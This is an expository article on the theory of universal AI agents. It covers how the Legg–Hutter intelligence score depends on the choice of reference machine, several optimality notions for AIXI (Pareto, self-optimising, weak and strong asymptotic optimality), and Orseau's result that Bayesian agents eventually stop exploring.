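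One can also keep the agent fixed and change the measure's reference machine. If all agents are scored on the dogmatic machine for π, AIXI built on that machine comes first by definition. π earns nearly the same reward as this AIXI in every environment, so it gets nearly the same score. Any computable policy can therefore come arbitrarily close to the top score, and Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that does nothing.

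The idle agent ranks first because other agents' scores fall. If it scores 0.3 on the ordinary machine, it still scores 0.3 under ξ′, because ν and ξ give it the same rewards. An agent that does something in the first step now scores at most 0.01, however well it did before. A different environment would also raise the idle agent's score. If an environment gives a reward of 1 in every cycle until the agent first does something, and 0 from then on, assigning it a weight of 0.99 raises the idle agent's score to at least 0.99.

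AIXI is incomputable, so it cannot take the place of π in these arguments. To lower the score of a given AIXI, Leike and Hutter use an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards. This AIXI's first action leads to hell, and any other first action leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 forever. They give this environment a weight of 0.99 and the old mixture a weight of 0.01. This AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99, whatever it does later.

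Under a measure like this, an agent's score depends almost entirely on its first action. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001, no deterministic policy has a score between 0.001 and 0.999. Leike adds that randomised policies fill the gap, since an agent that chooses its first action by a coin toss scores near 0.5. The measure still fits the general definition because it multiplies the agent's value in each environment by a positive weight and sums over all environments. Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg–Hutter score is entirely subjective unless one can single out a natural reference machine, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

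### The search for a natural machine

One can object that nobody would choose such machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that both of their constructions are unnatural. They hope the examples will guide the search for something better. The objection is partly justified in practice, because a programming language designed for another purpose is unlikely to single out one particular policy for punishment, and Legg and Veness had already obtained a plausible ranking of agents using one small language. But nobody has proved that natural machines avoid the problem, and nobody can until someone defines "natural".

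Philosophers have found the same problem in Solomonoff's predictor. Sven Neth, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, which has different basic operations, the second program is shorter. The name comes from Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every green emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", and which hypothesis is simpler depends on whether the language treats "grue" or "green" as basic. Neth argues that without a principled reason to prefer a machine on which the all-zeros program is shorter, the theory gives no reason to expect another zero.

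Ideal predictors built on different reference machines disagree less and less as data accumulate. This doesn't happen with the Legg–Hutter score, because changing the machine gives a different function of the policy, and no data can make the two functions agree.

Hutter's test for a natural machine is a short compiler on the reference machine, where a compiler is the prefix that makes one machine imitate another. Leike and Hutter consider adding the reverse condition, that the reference machine must have a short compiler on the new one. This should rule out machines that have very short programs for complicated and unusual environments. (Bill Hibbard has proposed a different constraint on machines.) Leike lists upper bounds on the compiler lengths for his bad machines, where U is the ordinary machine and K(U) is the length of its shortest description on itself:

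| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic, policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up (7 bits for ε = 0.01) |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(PA) + a constant | 0 |

The second condition excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because an agent that lives for a million steps needs a compiler of up to a million bits. The dogmatic prior is much harder to exclude. Running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes 7 extra bits for ε = 0.01 and 20 bits for ε = 0.000001. The number of bits needed to run the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one depends mainly on how complicated π is, and "do nothing" is about as simple as a policy can be. A programmer would only have to add a check that sets all rewards to zero after the first action. Any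 limit loose enough to allow two ordinary programming languages would probably allow this machine too.

The figure of 7 bits applies to an agent whose policy always has a value above 0.01. The corollaries about scores need a smaller ε, because AIXI has to keep following π for 90 steps even after the worst possible history. But ε need not be extremely small. With two possible percepts, 90 bits are enough to record everything the agent perceives in 90 steps. An environment that replays those percepts and then turns into heaven has a complexity of about 90 bits plus some overhead, and it keeps V above roughly 2 to the power of minus that complexity. The compiler would therefore need 90-odd bits plus a constant, which is still short. The heaven-and-hell measure needs fewer bits, because its environment takes very little to describe and giving the old mixture a weight of 0.01 takes 7 bits.

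The third row of the table is the *Gödel prior*, which harms AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI, without changing any agent's score. AIXItl searches through short proofs for programs that provably never overestimate the reward they will earn, then follows the one with the highest estimate. Leike builds a machine that also looks for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and would output an impossibly high estimate if it found one. If PA is consistent, the machine never finds one and behaves exactly like the ordinary machine. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl cannot verify any program, however much time and space it has. Two machines with the same output for every program can thus make AIXItl behave very differently, and no condition on compiler length would distinguish them.

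Leike and Hutter accept that even a strict limit on compiler length would still be circular, because a dogmatic machine is simple relative to another dogmatic machine.

Müller tried to do without a standard by comparing all universal computers with one another. He proposed that unnatural computers should be hard to imitate. In his example with the million coin tosses, the bad machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the ordinary one needs the whole string to imitate the bad one. He turned this idea into a random walk among computers. After reading one bit, a universal computer becomes a new computer, which treats all further input as the old one would after that bit. If both possible bits lead to universal computers, the walk moves to one of them at random. If only one does, the walk moves to that computer. If the walk had settled into stable long-run frequencies, these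 could have served as natural weights, and averaging over all computers with these weights would have removed the dependence on any single one.

Müller proved that the walk does not settle. He constructed an endless chain of universal computers in which the i-th computer reads i bits. If the bits are all zeros, the computer turns into an ordinary universal computer. Otherwise, it turns into the next one in the chain. The chances of moving to the next computer are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. A walk that starts at the beginning of the chain has a chance of staying in it forever equal to the product of these numbers, about 29%, which rules out stable frequencies.

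His second proof is more general. Relabelling the outputs of all computers in some fixed, computable way, such as swapping 0s and 1s, does not affect which computers can imitate which, or how long a program they need to do so. Weights based on imitation must therefore give a string and its relabelled versions the same probability. But relabellings can carry any string to infinitely many others, and infinitely many strings cannot all have the same positive probability. Müller found smaller families of computers on which the walk settles, but relabelling such a family produces another that is just as good and gives the strings different probabilities.

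Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the machine's influence must fail. He compares the relabelling to describing a gas, where one can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities and neither order is more correct. His conclusion is slightly broader than his proof, which covers only methods that treat all encodings as equal. Someone might have a good reason from outside the theory to prefer one encoding, but the choice of machine would then depend on that reason, which could not be derived from the mathematics of program length.

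### Doing without a natural machine

Another response is to accept only claims that are true on every reference machine. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, describe this as normal practice in algorithmic information theory. The theory they debate uses algorithmic probability to predict what a person will experience next, and it counts only machine-independent statements as its predictions. They justify this rule by noting that two universal priors differ by at most a constant factor, however long the string is. By contrast, if one coin is fair and another lands heads 51% of the time, the ratio of their probabilities for a run of heads grows without limit, because each further head multiplies it by 1.02.

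The rule suits prediction, where many important results hold on every machine. Some facts about the Legg–Hutter score also hold on every machine: all scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, the AIXI built for that machine has the highest score, and computable policies come arbitrarily close to that score without reaching it.

Changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose two deterministic policies, A and B, act alike through some history and then choose different actions. One environment can reproduce that history and then send A's choice to heaven and every other choice to hell, and another can do the same for B's choice. By the blending lemma, some universal prior puts nearly all its weight on the first environment, and another puts nearly all its weight on the second. A outranks B under the first prior and B outranks A under the second, provided that rewards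 still count after the policies diverge. A rule that accepts only rankings that hold under every universal prior therefore ranks no agent above another, not even AIXI above an agent that does nothing. Environments of this kind also make every policy Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some.

The remaining option is to accept that simplicity is relative and choose the machine according to what one already knows. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* recommends putting prior knowledge in front of the data, in the extreme case all of science. The combined sequence is then long, and the choice of machine makes little difference to the next prediction. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland develop this into a formal theory in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026). They concede that universal priors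 can be distributed arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed finite length, and replace simplicity with accessibility. For example, three words are enough to identify the text of *Hamlet* to someone who has memorised it, while someone without access to a copy needs to be given the whole play.

In their theory, the reference machine can consult a store of everything the observer knows. They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can do better than the universal one only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that is missing from the store. Anyone who knows of a better machine can put a description of it in the store. This is a good answer to which machine a predictor should use, because it explains why the choice should depend on the observer's own knowledge. The choice is still not objective, since observers with different stores will have different priors.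 A Legg–Hutter score on such a machine would depend on what the examiner knows.

The theorem also covers only prediction. Knowledge can protect an agent from a particular dogmatic prior. If the record shows that other agents departed from π without harm, it rules out the environment that punishes every departure. But the same record also fits an environment in which the punishments begin tomorrow. It cannot lower that environment's weight relative to the harmless alternative, so the ratio of the two weights still depends on the reference machine. If the weight of the environment with delayed punishments is high enough, AIXI will follow π tomorrow as well, and it will not find out whether the threat was real.

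## What "optimal" can mean for an agent that must learn its environment

If an agent knows its environment, the optimal policy is the one with the highest value there, and finding it is a matter of computation. An agent that has to learn its environment can't meet this standard everywhere, because it must choose its first action before it has seen anything, and the best first action in one environment may be the worst in another. Theorists have therefore proposed weaker standards. A useful standard must be met by some policies but not all. Unlike the Legg–Hutter score, it should also not depend on the reference machine.

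### Pareto optimality

A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that AIXI has this property. Every environment has a positive weight, so a policy that beat AIXI in this way would have a higher weighted sum of values, which is impossible because AIXI maximizes that sum. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as necessary for any agent that aims to be optimal.

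Leike and Hutter showed that every policy meets this condition in the class of all computable environments. Take any policy π, and suppose that some rival σ does better in at least one environment. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history that both can reach, at a time when rewards still count. Let h be the first such history and k the step at which their actions differ. Now take an environment of the kind that can reverse the ranking of two agents. It replays the observations and rewards in h, then leads to heaven if the agent takes π's action and to hell if it takes any other.

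In this environment both policies reproduce h and collect the same rewards until step k. From then on π receives all the available reward and σ receives none, so σ does worse than π here. With a discount factor of 0.95 and ten shared steps, π finishes ahead by 0.60. The same construction works against every rival, so no rival does at least as well as π in every environment.

The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store a finite history and one action. Leike later extended the proof to randomised policies by rewarding an action that π takes with a higher probability than σ does. The environment also needs only finitely many internal states, so every policy, including AIXI and an agent that never does anything, is Pareto optimal even in much smaller classes.

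### Balanced Pareto optimality

Hutter already thought plain Pareto optimality too weak in 2002. A rival that does much better in many environments and slightly worse in a few would not count against a policy's Pareto optimality, although most people would prefer the rival. He therefore called a policy π *balanced Pareto optimal* if, for every other policy σ,

$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu \left( V^{\pi}_{\nu} - V^{\sigma}_{\nu} \right) \ge 0,$$

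where $w_\nu$ is the weight of environment ν. Whatever σ gains in some environments, it loses at least as much in others, once the weights are taken into account. Suppose σ does worse than π in a single environment of 10 bits, by 0.1. With weights of 2 to the power −K, it can then do better by at most 0.05 in an environment of 9 bits, and by at most 0.4 in one of 12 bits.

The sum splits into π's Legg–Hutter score and σ's, so a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when no policy has a higher score. *Bayes optimality* is nearly the same, but it requires the highest value in the universal mixture after every history, including histories the policy would never produce. Both standards therefore depend on the reference machine, as the score does.

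### Self-optimising policies

Another approach is to ignore early mistakes and judge an agent by its long-run performance. Hutter called a policy *self-optimising* in a class if its value converges to the best attainable value in every environment of the class. For any class of environments and any positive weights, let $\pi_\xi$ be the policy that maximises expected reward in the weighted mixture. Hutter proved that if the class has any self-optimising policies, $\pi_\xi$ is one of them.

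The proof compares shortfalls, where a policy's shortfall in an environment is the best attainable value minus the policy's own. Let μ be the true environment and σ a self-optimising policy. With the weights as they stand after the history so far,

$$w_\mu \left( V^{*}_{\mu} - V^{\pi_\xi}_{\mu} \right) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu \left( V^{*}_{\nu} - V^{\pi_\xi}_{\nu} \right) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu \left( V^{*}_{\nu} - V^{\sigma}_{\nu} \right),$$

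where V* is the best attainable value. The first inequality holds because no shortfall is negative, and the second because no policy has a higher weighted value than $\pi_\xi$. The right-hand side goes to zero, since σ is self-optimising. The weight of the true environment on the left does not go to zero, except with probability zero. So the shortfall of $\pi_\xi$ in the true environment has to vanish.

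Hutter's main application is to Markov decision processes, in which the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. He calls such a process *ergodic* if some policy visits every state infinitely often, so the agent can always get back to any state it needs. A simple policy then satisfies the theorem: act at random for a while to estimate how the process works, then do whatever is best according to those estimates. An agent that lives for m steps can spend about m to the power 2/3 of them on the random phase. For a lifetime of a million steps, that is 10,000 steps, or 1%. As m grows, the errors in the estimates shrink at the same rate as this share.

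With discounting, the theorem applies only if the agent's horizon keeps growing. Suppose step k has weight 1/k². Ten random steps then use up about 1% of the remaining weight at step 1,000, and about 0.001% at step 1,000,000, so the agent can run longer and longer experiments without using up much of the remaining weight. With a discount factor of 0.95, ten random steps use up 40% of the remaining weight at any step. Leike adds that under a bounded horizon a dogmatic prior can limit a Bayesian agent's performance even in ergodic processes.

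The class of all computable environments has no self-optimising policies. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that the definition requires convergence along every history, including histories full of actions that the policy would not have chosen. Consider two environments in which action 0 always earns 1/2, but action 1 leads to heaven in the first and to hell in the second. A history that consists only of action 0 fits both, however long it is. After such a history, a policy must take action 1 soon to approach the best value in the first environment, but must never take it to approach the best value in the second.

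Leike calls the theorem "a source of great confusion", because one of Hutter's statements of it leaves unclear how the histories come about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists Pareto optimality and self-optimisation among the good properties that AIXI shares with Bayesian agents in general. Neither is much reason to prefer AIXI in the class of environments for which Hutter designed it, because every policy is Pareto optimal there and the condition for self-optimisation fails.

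Traps also prevent agents from meeting a standard that is common in work on smaller problems. An agent's *regret* after m steps is the total reward of the best policy in hindsight minus the agent's own, and the usual aim is for regret to grow more slowly than m. Suppose one first action leads to heaven and the other to hell, and the agent can't know which is which. Whichever it picks, its regret is m in one of the two possible environments. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is m/2 in both, which still grows in proportion to m. A related standard requires the agent to be within some ε of the best value after a set deadline, with high probability. Leike thinks such results are probably impossible for so large a class of environments.

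### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter kept the idea of convergence but applied it only to the histories that the agent itself produces. Write $h_t$ for the history before step t. A policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class if, for every environment μ in the class,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \left[ V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t) \right] = 0.$$

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the same is true of the average over time:

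$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left[ V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t) \right] = 0.$$

If chance is involved, the limits must hold with probability 1. Neither formula contains weights, so the choice of reference machine doesn't affect whether a policy qualifies.

Both formulas compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current situation. An agent that has fallen into hell gets nothing, but no other policy could get anything from there either, so its shortfall is zero. An agent can therefore be asymptotically optimal in the heaven and hell example by trying action 1 once, because whatever happens, it will be acting optimally from then on. Lattimore and Hutter call this unfortunate but believe that any learning algorithm faces this problem when some mistakes are irreversible.

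Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, use a simple game to separate the two standards. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and action 0 does so with probability 1/3. A strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing action 1 must approach 1, while a weakly optimal agent only has to choose it in a share of steps that approaches 1. Take an agent that always plays action 1 except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps, and their share falls toward 0, so it meets the weak standard in this game. But with a discount factor of 0.95, each mistake lowers its value by at least 1/60, however late it comes, so the agent fails the strong standard.

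Lattimore and Hutter allowed a vanishing share of serious errors because they believed that an agent could not learn the true environment without making some. They concede that taking the average is somewhat arbitrary and that one could demand far fewer errors. Leike discusses another version, *asymptotic optimality in mean*, which requires the expected shortfall to go to zero. An agent may then keep making bad mistakes as long as their probability vanishes. In general, asymptotic optimality in mean neither implies weak asymptotic optimality nor follows from it, but for a deterministic policy in deterministic environments it is equivalent to strong asymptotic optimality.

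### Lattimore and Hutter's theorem

The theorem has three parts, and later results depend on its exact assumptions. The class consists of all deterministic computable environments. There are finitely many actions and observations, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The discount function is computable, its weights have a finite sum, and the total weight on future rewards is always positive. A policy is a deterministic function from histories to actions, and it need not be computable unless the theorem explicitly requires it.

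| Part | Policies covered | Discount function | What is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All deterministic policies | Any computable one | Strong asymptotic optimality |
| 2 | Computable deterministic policies | Any | Weak asymptotic optimality |
| 3 | All deterministic policies | 1/(k(k+1)) | Weak asymptotic optimality |

Parts 1 and 3 use the same strategy. In a dull environment, a policy that meets the standard can't spend much time on the worse action. A second environment differs only in giving a better reward after a long run of that action, so this policy can't tell the two environments apart.

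**Part 1.** In the dull environment, "up" always earns 1/2 and "down" always earns 0, so the best policy is to play "up" forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, the next six steps carry just over a quarter of the weight on all remaining rewards. A policy about to play six "downs" in a row therefore has a value of at most 3/8, which is at least 1/8 below the optimal value of 1/2. A strongly optimal policy can fall this far short only finitely often, so after some time T it never again plays six "downs" in a row.

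The second environment is identical to the first up to time T. After T, the sixth "down" in a row earns a reward of 1, and so does every "down" after that. The policy never plays such a run, so it gets the same observations and rewards as in the first environment and continues to earn at most 1/2. An agent that switched to "down" would get nothing for five steps and 1 on every step after that, for a value of 0.77. Under any computable discount function, the policy's value stays at least 1/4 below the best possible value forever. Because the policy is strongly optimal in the first environment, it cannot be strongly optimal in the second.

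The program for the second environment contains the number T and a rule for the length of the run, but it does not have to contain the policy, so the argument also covers incomputable policies. T has to exist, but nobody has to be able to work it out.

The argument needs a fixed T, which a randomised policy may not have. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less often but never stops. Lattimore and Hutter write in their abstract that no agent can satisfy the strong version, which is broader than what they proved. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) later described a randomised agent with a bounded horizon that satisfies the strong version.

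The proof also needs infinitely many environments, one for each possible T. For a finite class of deterministic environments, *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) constructs an agent that eventually acts optimally at every step.

**Part 2.** Let π be any computable policy, and consider an environment that gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever it does something other than what π would do, and 0 otherwise. The environment is computable because π is. π earns nothing there, while a policy that always acts differently from π earns 1 at every step. π's shortfall is therefore always 1, and so is its average.

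Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable policy with a source of random numbers could do better, though they thought it unlikely. A small change to the environment appears to rule this out. Suppose there are two actions, and the environment rewards the one that π is less likely to take, or either one if the two probabilities are too close to tell apart. In this environment, π earns little more than 1/2 on average, while the best policy earns 1.

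Lattimore and Hutter do not think this part is fatal to artificial intelligence, because the hostile environment is about as complex as the policy, and the world does not in general seem to be designed against a particular agent. They do see a difficulty if the environment is itself a learning agent, because the two could become ever more complex in response to each other. They also point out that computable agents can be weakly optimal in smaller classes of environments, such as deterministic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and rational rewards.

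If step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), the total weight from step t onwards is 1/t. Half of that weight lies between steps t and 2t, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. In the dull environment, "up" earns 1/2 and "down" now earns 1/4.

Suppose the policy plays "down" without a break from step 1,000 to step 2,000. Throughout the first half of this run, its value is at least 1/16 too low. Those 500 steps are a quarter of the first 2,000, so the average shortfall up to step 2,000 is at least 1/64. The same calculation applies to a run from any t to 2t. If the policy made such runs infinitely often, the average would keep returning to 1/64 or more and could not converge to zero. So a weakly optimal policy must stop making them after some time T.

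In the second environment, every "down" after a run from t to 2t that begins after T gives a reward of 1. An agent that starts such a run gets 1/4 for half of the remaining weight and 1 for the other half, or about 5/8 overall. The policy never finds this reward and stays at 1/2 or below. It therefore falls short by about 1/8 or more at every step from then on, so its average shortfall does not go to zero.

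The trouble is that a single proper experiment takes up a fixed share of the agent's whole life so far. Under geometric discounting, an experiment of fixed length covers nearly all the discount weight, and the agent can repeat it less and less often. Lattimore and Hutter showed that a weakly optimal policy exists in that case, although it is incomputable. Leike's more general result is that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal unless the effective horizon becomes negligible compared with the agent's age. A longer horizon therefore reduces the relative loss from learning in an ergodic Markov decision process, where an experiment of moderate length reveals everything, but it lengthens the search in the class of all computable environments, where the hidden reward may lie a whole horizon away.

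According to Lattimore and Hutter, all the impossibility results still hold in Legg and Hutter's original setting, which has no discount and a cap on total reward, but the proof that a weakly optimal policy exists does not. Accepting a small permanent error would not help much either. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses strong asymptotic *ε-optimality*, which allows a shortfall of up to ε in the long run. The shortfalls in the proof of part 1 are at least 1/8 and 1/4, so the same argument shows that no deterministic policy meets this standard when ε is below 1/8.

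### The verdict of 2015

Leike and Hutter reviewed these standards in 2015 and rejected all but one. Pareto optimality was trivial, balanced Pareto optimality depended on the reference machine, self-optimisation did not apply to the class of environments, and strong asymptotic optimality was impossible. That left weak asymptotic optimality as "the only possible nontrivial optimality notion". Lattimore had shown that an agent called BayesExp, which adds phases of exploration to AIXI, achieves it with any reference machine, as long as the horizon does not grow too fast.

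The word "impossible" was based on part 1 of the 2011 theorem. It was correct for Leike and Hutter's paper, which defines policies as deterministic, but it does not apply to agents that can randomise. In his thesis a year later, Leike stressed this restriction to deterministic policies and named asymptotic optimality in general, rather than its weak form, as the only standard that is both objective and non-trivial.

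Leike and Hutter had reservations about the remaining notion, weak asymptotic optimality. An agent can achieve it by walking into a trap, and BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward. They ended by asking what a good standard would be. Leike adds that any finite number of steps is irrelevant to asymptotic optimality, so an agent can be idle for any finite time before it starts to learn. This fits badly with discounting, which puts most of the weight on the near future.

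Leike and Hutter's 2015 verdict is about which guarantees an agent can have, such as weak asymptotic optimality. A policy either has this guarantee or lacks it, and failing in a single environment is enough to lose it, but the first million steps do not matter. The Legg–Hutter score is a weighted sum in which the first steps matter most, and doing badly in one environment may lower it very little. Leike and Hutter rejected the top score as a standard of optimality because it depends on the choice of universal machine. They did not find that weakly asymptotically optimal agents score highly, let alone that only they do. AIXI gets the highest score when the measure uses the same universal machine as AIXI's prior, yet it is not weakly asymptotically optimal.

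## Why the highest-scoring agent stops exploring

Hutter had expected AIXI to explore enough. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, an early account of the agent, he suggested that a long enough horizon or a general enough prior would remove nearly all the difficulty of balancing *exploration* (trying options whose results are uncertain) against *exploitation* (using the best option known so far). Lattimore and Hutter report that he later conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones.

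Orseau refuted the conjecture in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) by proving that AIXI, as Hutter then defined it, is sometimes suboptimal. He extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any *static* prior, meaning one whose weights are fixed in advance and change only through Bayesian updating. No choice of reference machine therefore avoids the result. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents handle exploration in a principled way. Orseau's follow-up, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), covers agents whose horizon a program can calculate.

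### When an untried option is not worth trying

The basic mechanism needs only two options. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and a known option pays 0.5 at every step. An untried option pays 1 forever with probability p. Otherwise it pays 0 once, and the agent goes back to the known option having lost one step. The first step carries 5% of the weight on all future rewards, so the value of trying is

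$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\,(0.05 \cdot 0 + 0.95 \cdot 0.5) = 0.475 + 0.525\,p.$$

This exceeds 0.5 only if p is greater than 1/21, or about 0.048.

An agent with p = 0.03 values trying the other option at 0.491, so it stays with the known option, which gives a reward of 0.5 per step. That reward is the same whether or not the other option is good, so receiving it doesn't change p. After a million steps p is still 0.03, and the agent makes the same choice. If the untried option is good, the agent loses 0.5 per step forever. Its average shortfall is therefore 0.5, so it fails even the weak standard.

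Hutter was right that a longer horizon encourages exploration. For a discount factor γ, the threshold is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which falls to about 0.001 for γ = 0.999 but stays above zero for every γ below 1.

### Accurate forecasts of its own future

The agent in this example makes no mistake about anything it experiences. It expects 0.5 from the known option and gets 0.5. Hutter proved a general result of this kind, *on-policy convergence*. If a policy π acts in the true environment μ, and the mixture ξ gives μ a positive weight, then with probability 1

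$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t) \to 0.$$

The first term is the value that the agent expects from its policy, and the second is the value that the policy really has.

The reason is much the same as for Solomonoff's predictor, because once the policy is fixed, the agent's perceptions form a sequence to predict. Leike and Hutter say the agent learns to predict the parts of the environment it sees. The theorem covers only the policy that produces the history. In the example, the agent's estimate for trying the other option stays at 0.491 forever, although the true value is 1.

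Orseau's argument depends on the agent learning what its own exploration earns. On-policy convergence also applies to any exploration in the policy, so an agent that kept exploring without success would learn exactly how little it earns by exploring.

### Why no prior prevents the mistake

A luckier prior may not be enough to prevent this mistake. With p = 0.1, the agent would have tried the option once and learned whether it worked at that time. But an option that fails today may work tomorrow, and an agent that considers all computable environments has to allow for that.

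Cohen and colleagues consider an example with a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives no reward before some unknown step i, and a reward of 1 from that step on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, 1/4 to it starting at step 0, 1/12 to step 1, 1/24 to step 2, and so on. Trying action 1 at step 0 and switching to action 0 if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so this agent has to explore early.

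Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting point up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. A further attempt is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\cdot 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. Taking action 0 reveals nothing new, so the calculation never changes and the agent never tries again. With a discount factor of 0.95, a failure at step 19 or later is already enough. If action 1 starts to pay just after the agent's last attempt, the agent loses 1/2 per step forever.

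A prior that gave more weight to late starting points would only postpone the last attempt. There are infinitely many possible starting points, and their weights can't add up to more than 1, so the combined weight of those still to come must shrink toward zero, while the weight of "never" stays the same.

This example uses one simple family of environments, but the full theorem covers every prior over the computable environments, including dogmatic ones. A dogmatic prior can make the agent expect hell unless it explores at regular intervals, and the agent will then keep exploring as long as doing so earns it a reasonable reward. Orseau's result requires an environment in which even this agent stops exploring.

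Leike gives a short proof with such an environment. The agent can stay where it is, for a reward of 1/2 per step, or take a detour that gives no reward and eventually brings it back. A detour that starts at step t lasts until at most 1/t of the discount weight remaining at step t is left. With a discount factor of 0.95, the detour lasts 135 steps at t = 1,000 and 270 steps at t = 1,000,000. If step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), it lasts 999,000 steps at t = 1,000. The detour grows with the agent's horizon, so a more far-sighted agent is no safer. The environment's program has to calculate the length of the detour, so the discount function must be computable.

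Suppose AIXI kept taking detours forever in this environment, and the environment has a complexity of 20 bits, so its weight is about one in a million.

1. The environment is deterministic and has predicted every percept with certainty, so its weight never falls below one in a million.
2. Staying put forever would earn 1/2 there, and no environment pays less than 0. Whenever AIXI is at the starting point, it can therefore expect a value of at least about one in two million.
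3. When AIXI is about to leave at step t, its true value is at most 1/t, because nearly all the weight falls on steps without reward.
4. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's expected value approaches its true value. Late enough in its life, it would have to expect less than one in two million from leaving.

The second and fourth points contradict each other, since AIXI always chooses an action with the highest expected value. So there is a last detour, after which AIXI always stays put. The proof works for every prior because the long detours push the reward from exploring so low that any other plan looks better.

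The second half of the proof uses a copy of the environment that is identical up to some step t₀ after AIXI's last detour. From then on, leaving gives a reward of 1 immediately and at every later step. AIXI never leaves, so it sees exactly what it saw in the original environment and continues to receive 1/2. At every step from t₀ on, the best attainable value is 1 and AIXI's is 1/2. The average shortfall therefore tends to 1/2, which rules out both weak and strong asymptotic optimality. AIXI fails to be weakly optimal even with a discount factor of 0.95, for which a weakly optimal policy exists.

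Lattimore and Hutter describe the theorem as holding in some environments and for some histories. This is enough to break the guarantee, but it does not mean that AIXI stops exploring everywhere.

Orseau's theorem also differs from the result about dogmatic priors, because it shows that AIXI fails in some environment whatever its prior. A better prior can delay the failure or confine it to more complicated environments, but can't remove it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites Orseau alongside Leike and Hutter when it explains AIXI's failure to converge by the possibility of choosing a bad prior. That explanation is correct for the dogmatic prior, but not for Orseau's theorem.

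### A defect, or a sound decision

Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*. The agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and that exploring further would not gain more reward than it loses. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about whether it is a fault.

A discounting agent has little time to explore because it must start collecting reward as soon as possible. At the beginning it knows almost nothing and relies on its prior, and if it then explores too little, it keeps the prior's biases indefinitely. Leike and Hutter call this the underlying problem behind their negative results about AIXI and suggest adding a separate exploration component.

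Orseau's 2013 abstract defends AIXI's behavior as "still the most rational one", though suboptimal in a certain sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly says that AIXI explores when it expects the information to be useful, and naturally stops once it is certain enough about its environment. On this view, stopping is part of behaving optimally in expectation under AIXI's prior.

Suppose 100 agents face the choice between the two options, and three of them are in worlds where the untried option is good. If all of them try it, the three gain 0.5 each in value, or 1.5 in total, and the other 97 lose 0.025 each, or about 2.4 in total. Never trying is therefore the better policy for the group, although three of its members lose by it forever. A permanent mistake can also be small by the agent's own measure. If AIXI's error begins at step 100 and never ends, it lowers the agent's initial value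 in that environment by only 0.003, because the discount leaves so little weight on later steps.

The case for stopping is stronger when exploration can do lasting harm. Suppose a failed attempt leads to hell instead of wasting a single step. The value of trying is then p, so the agent should try only if p exceeds 0.5, whatever its discount factor. If p = 0.3, an agent that declines will miss heaven three times in ten and avoid hell the other seven times. It would have to try anyway to be asymptotically optimal.

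Cohen and colleagues prove that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated in dangerous environments, so they consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, which few people would call a failure to learn, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might constantly be missing out on something enormous.

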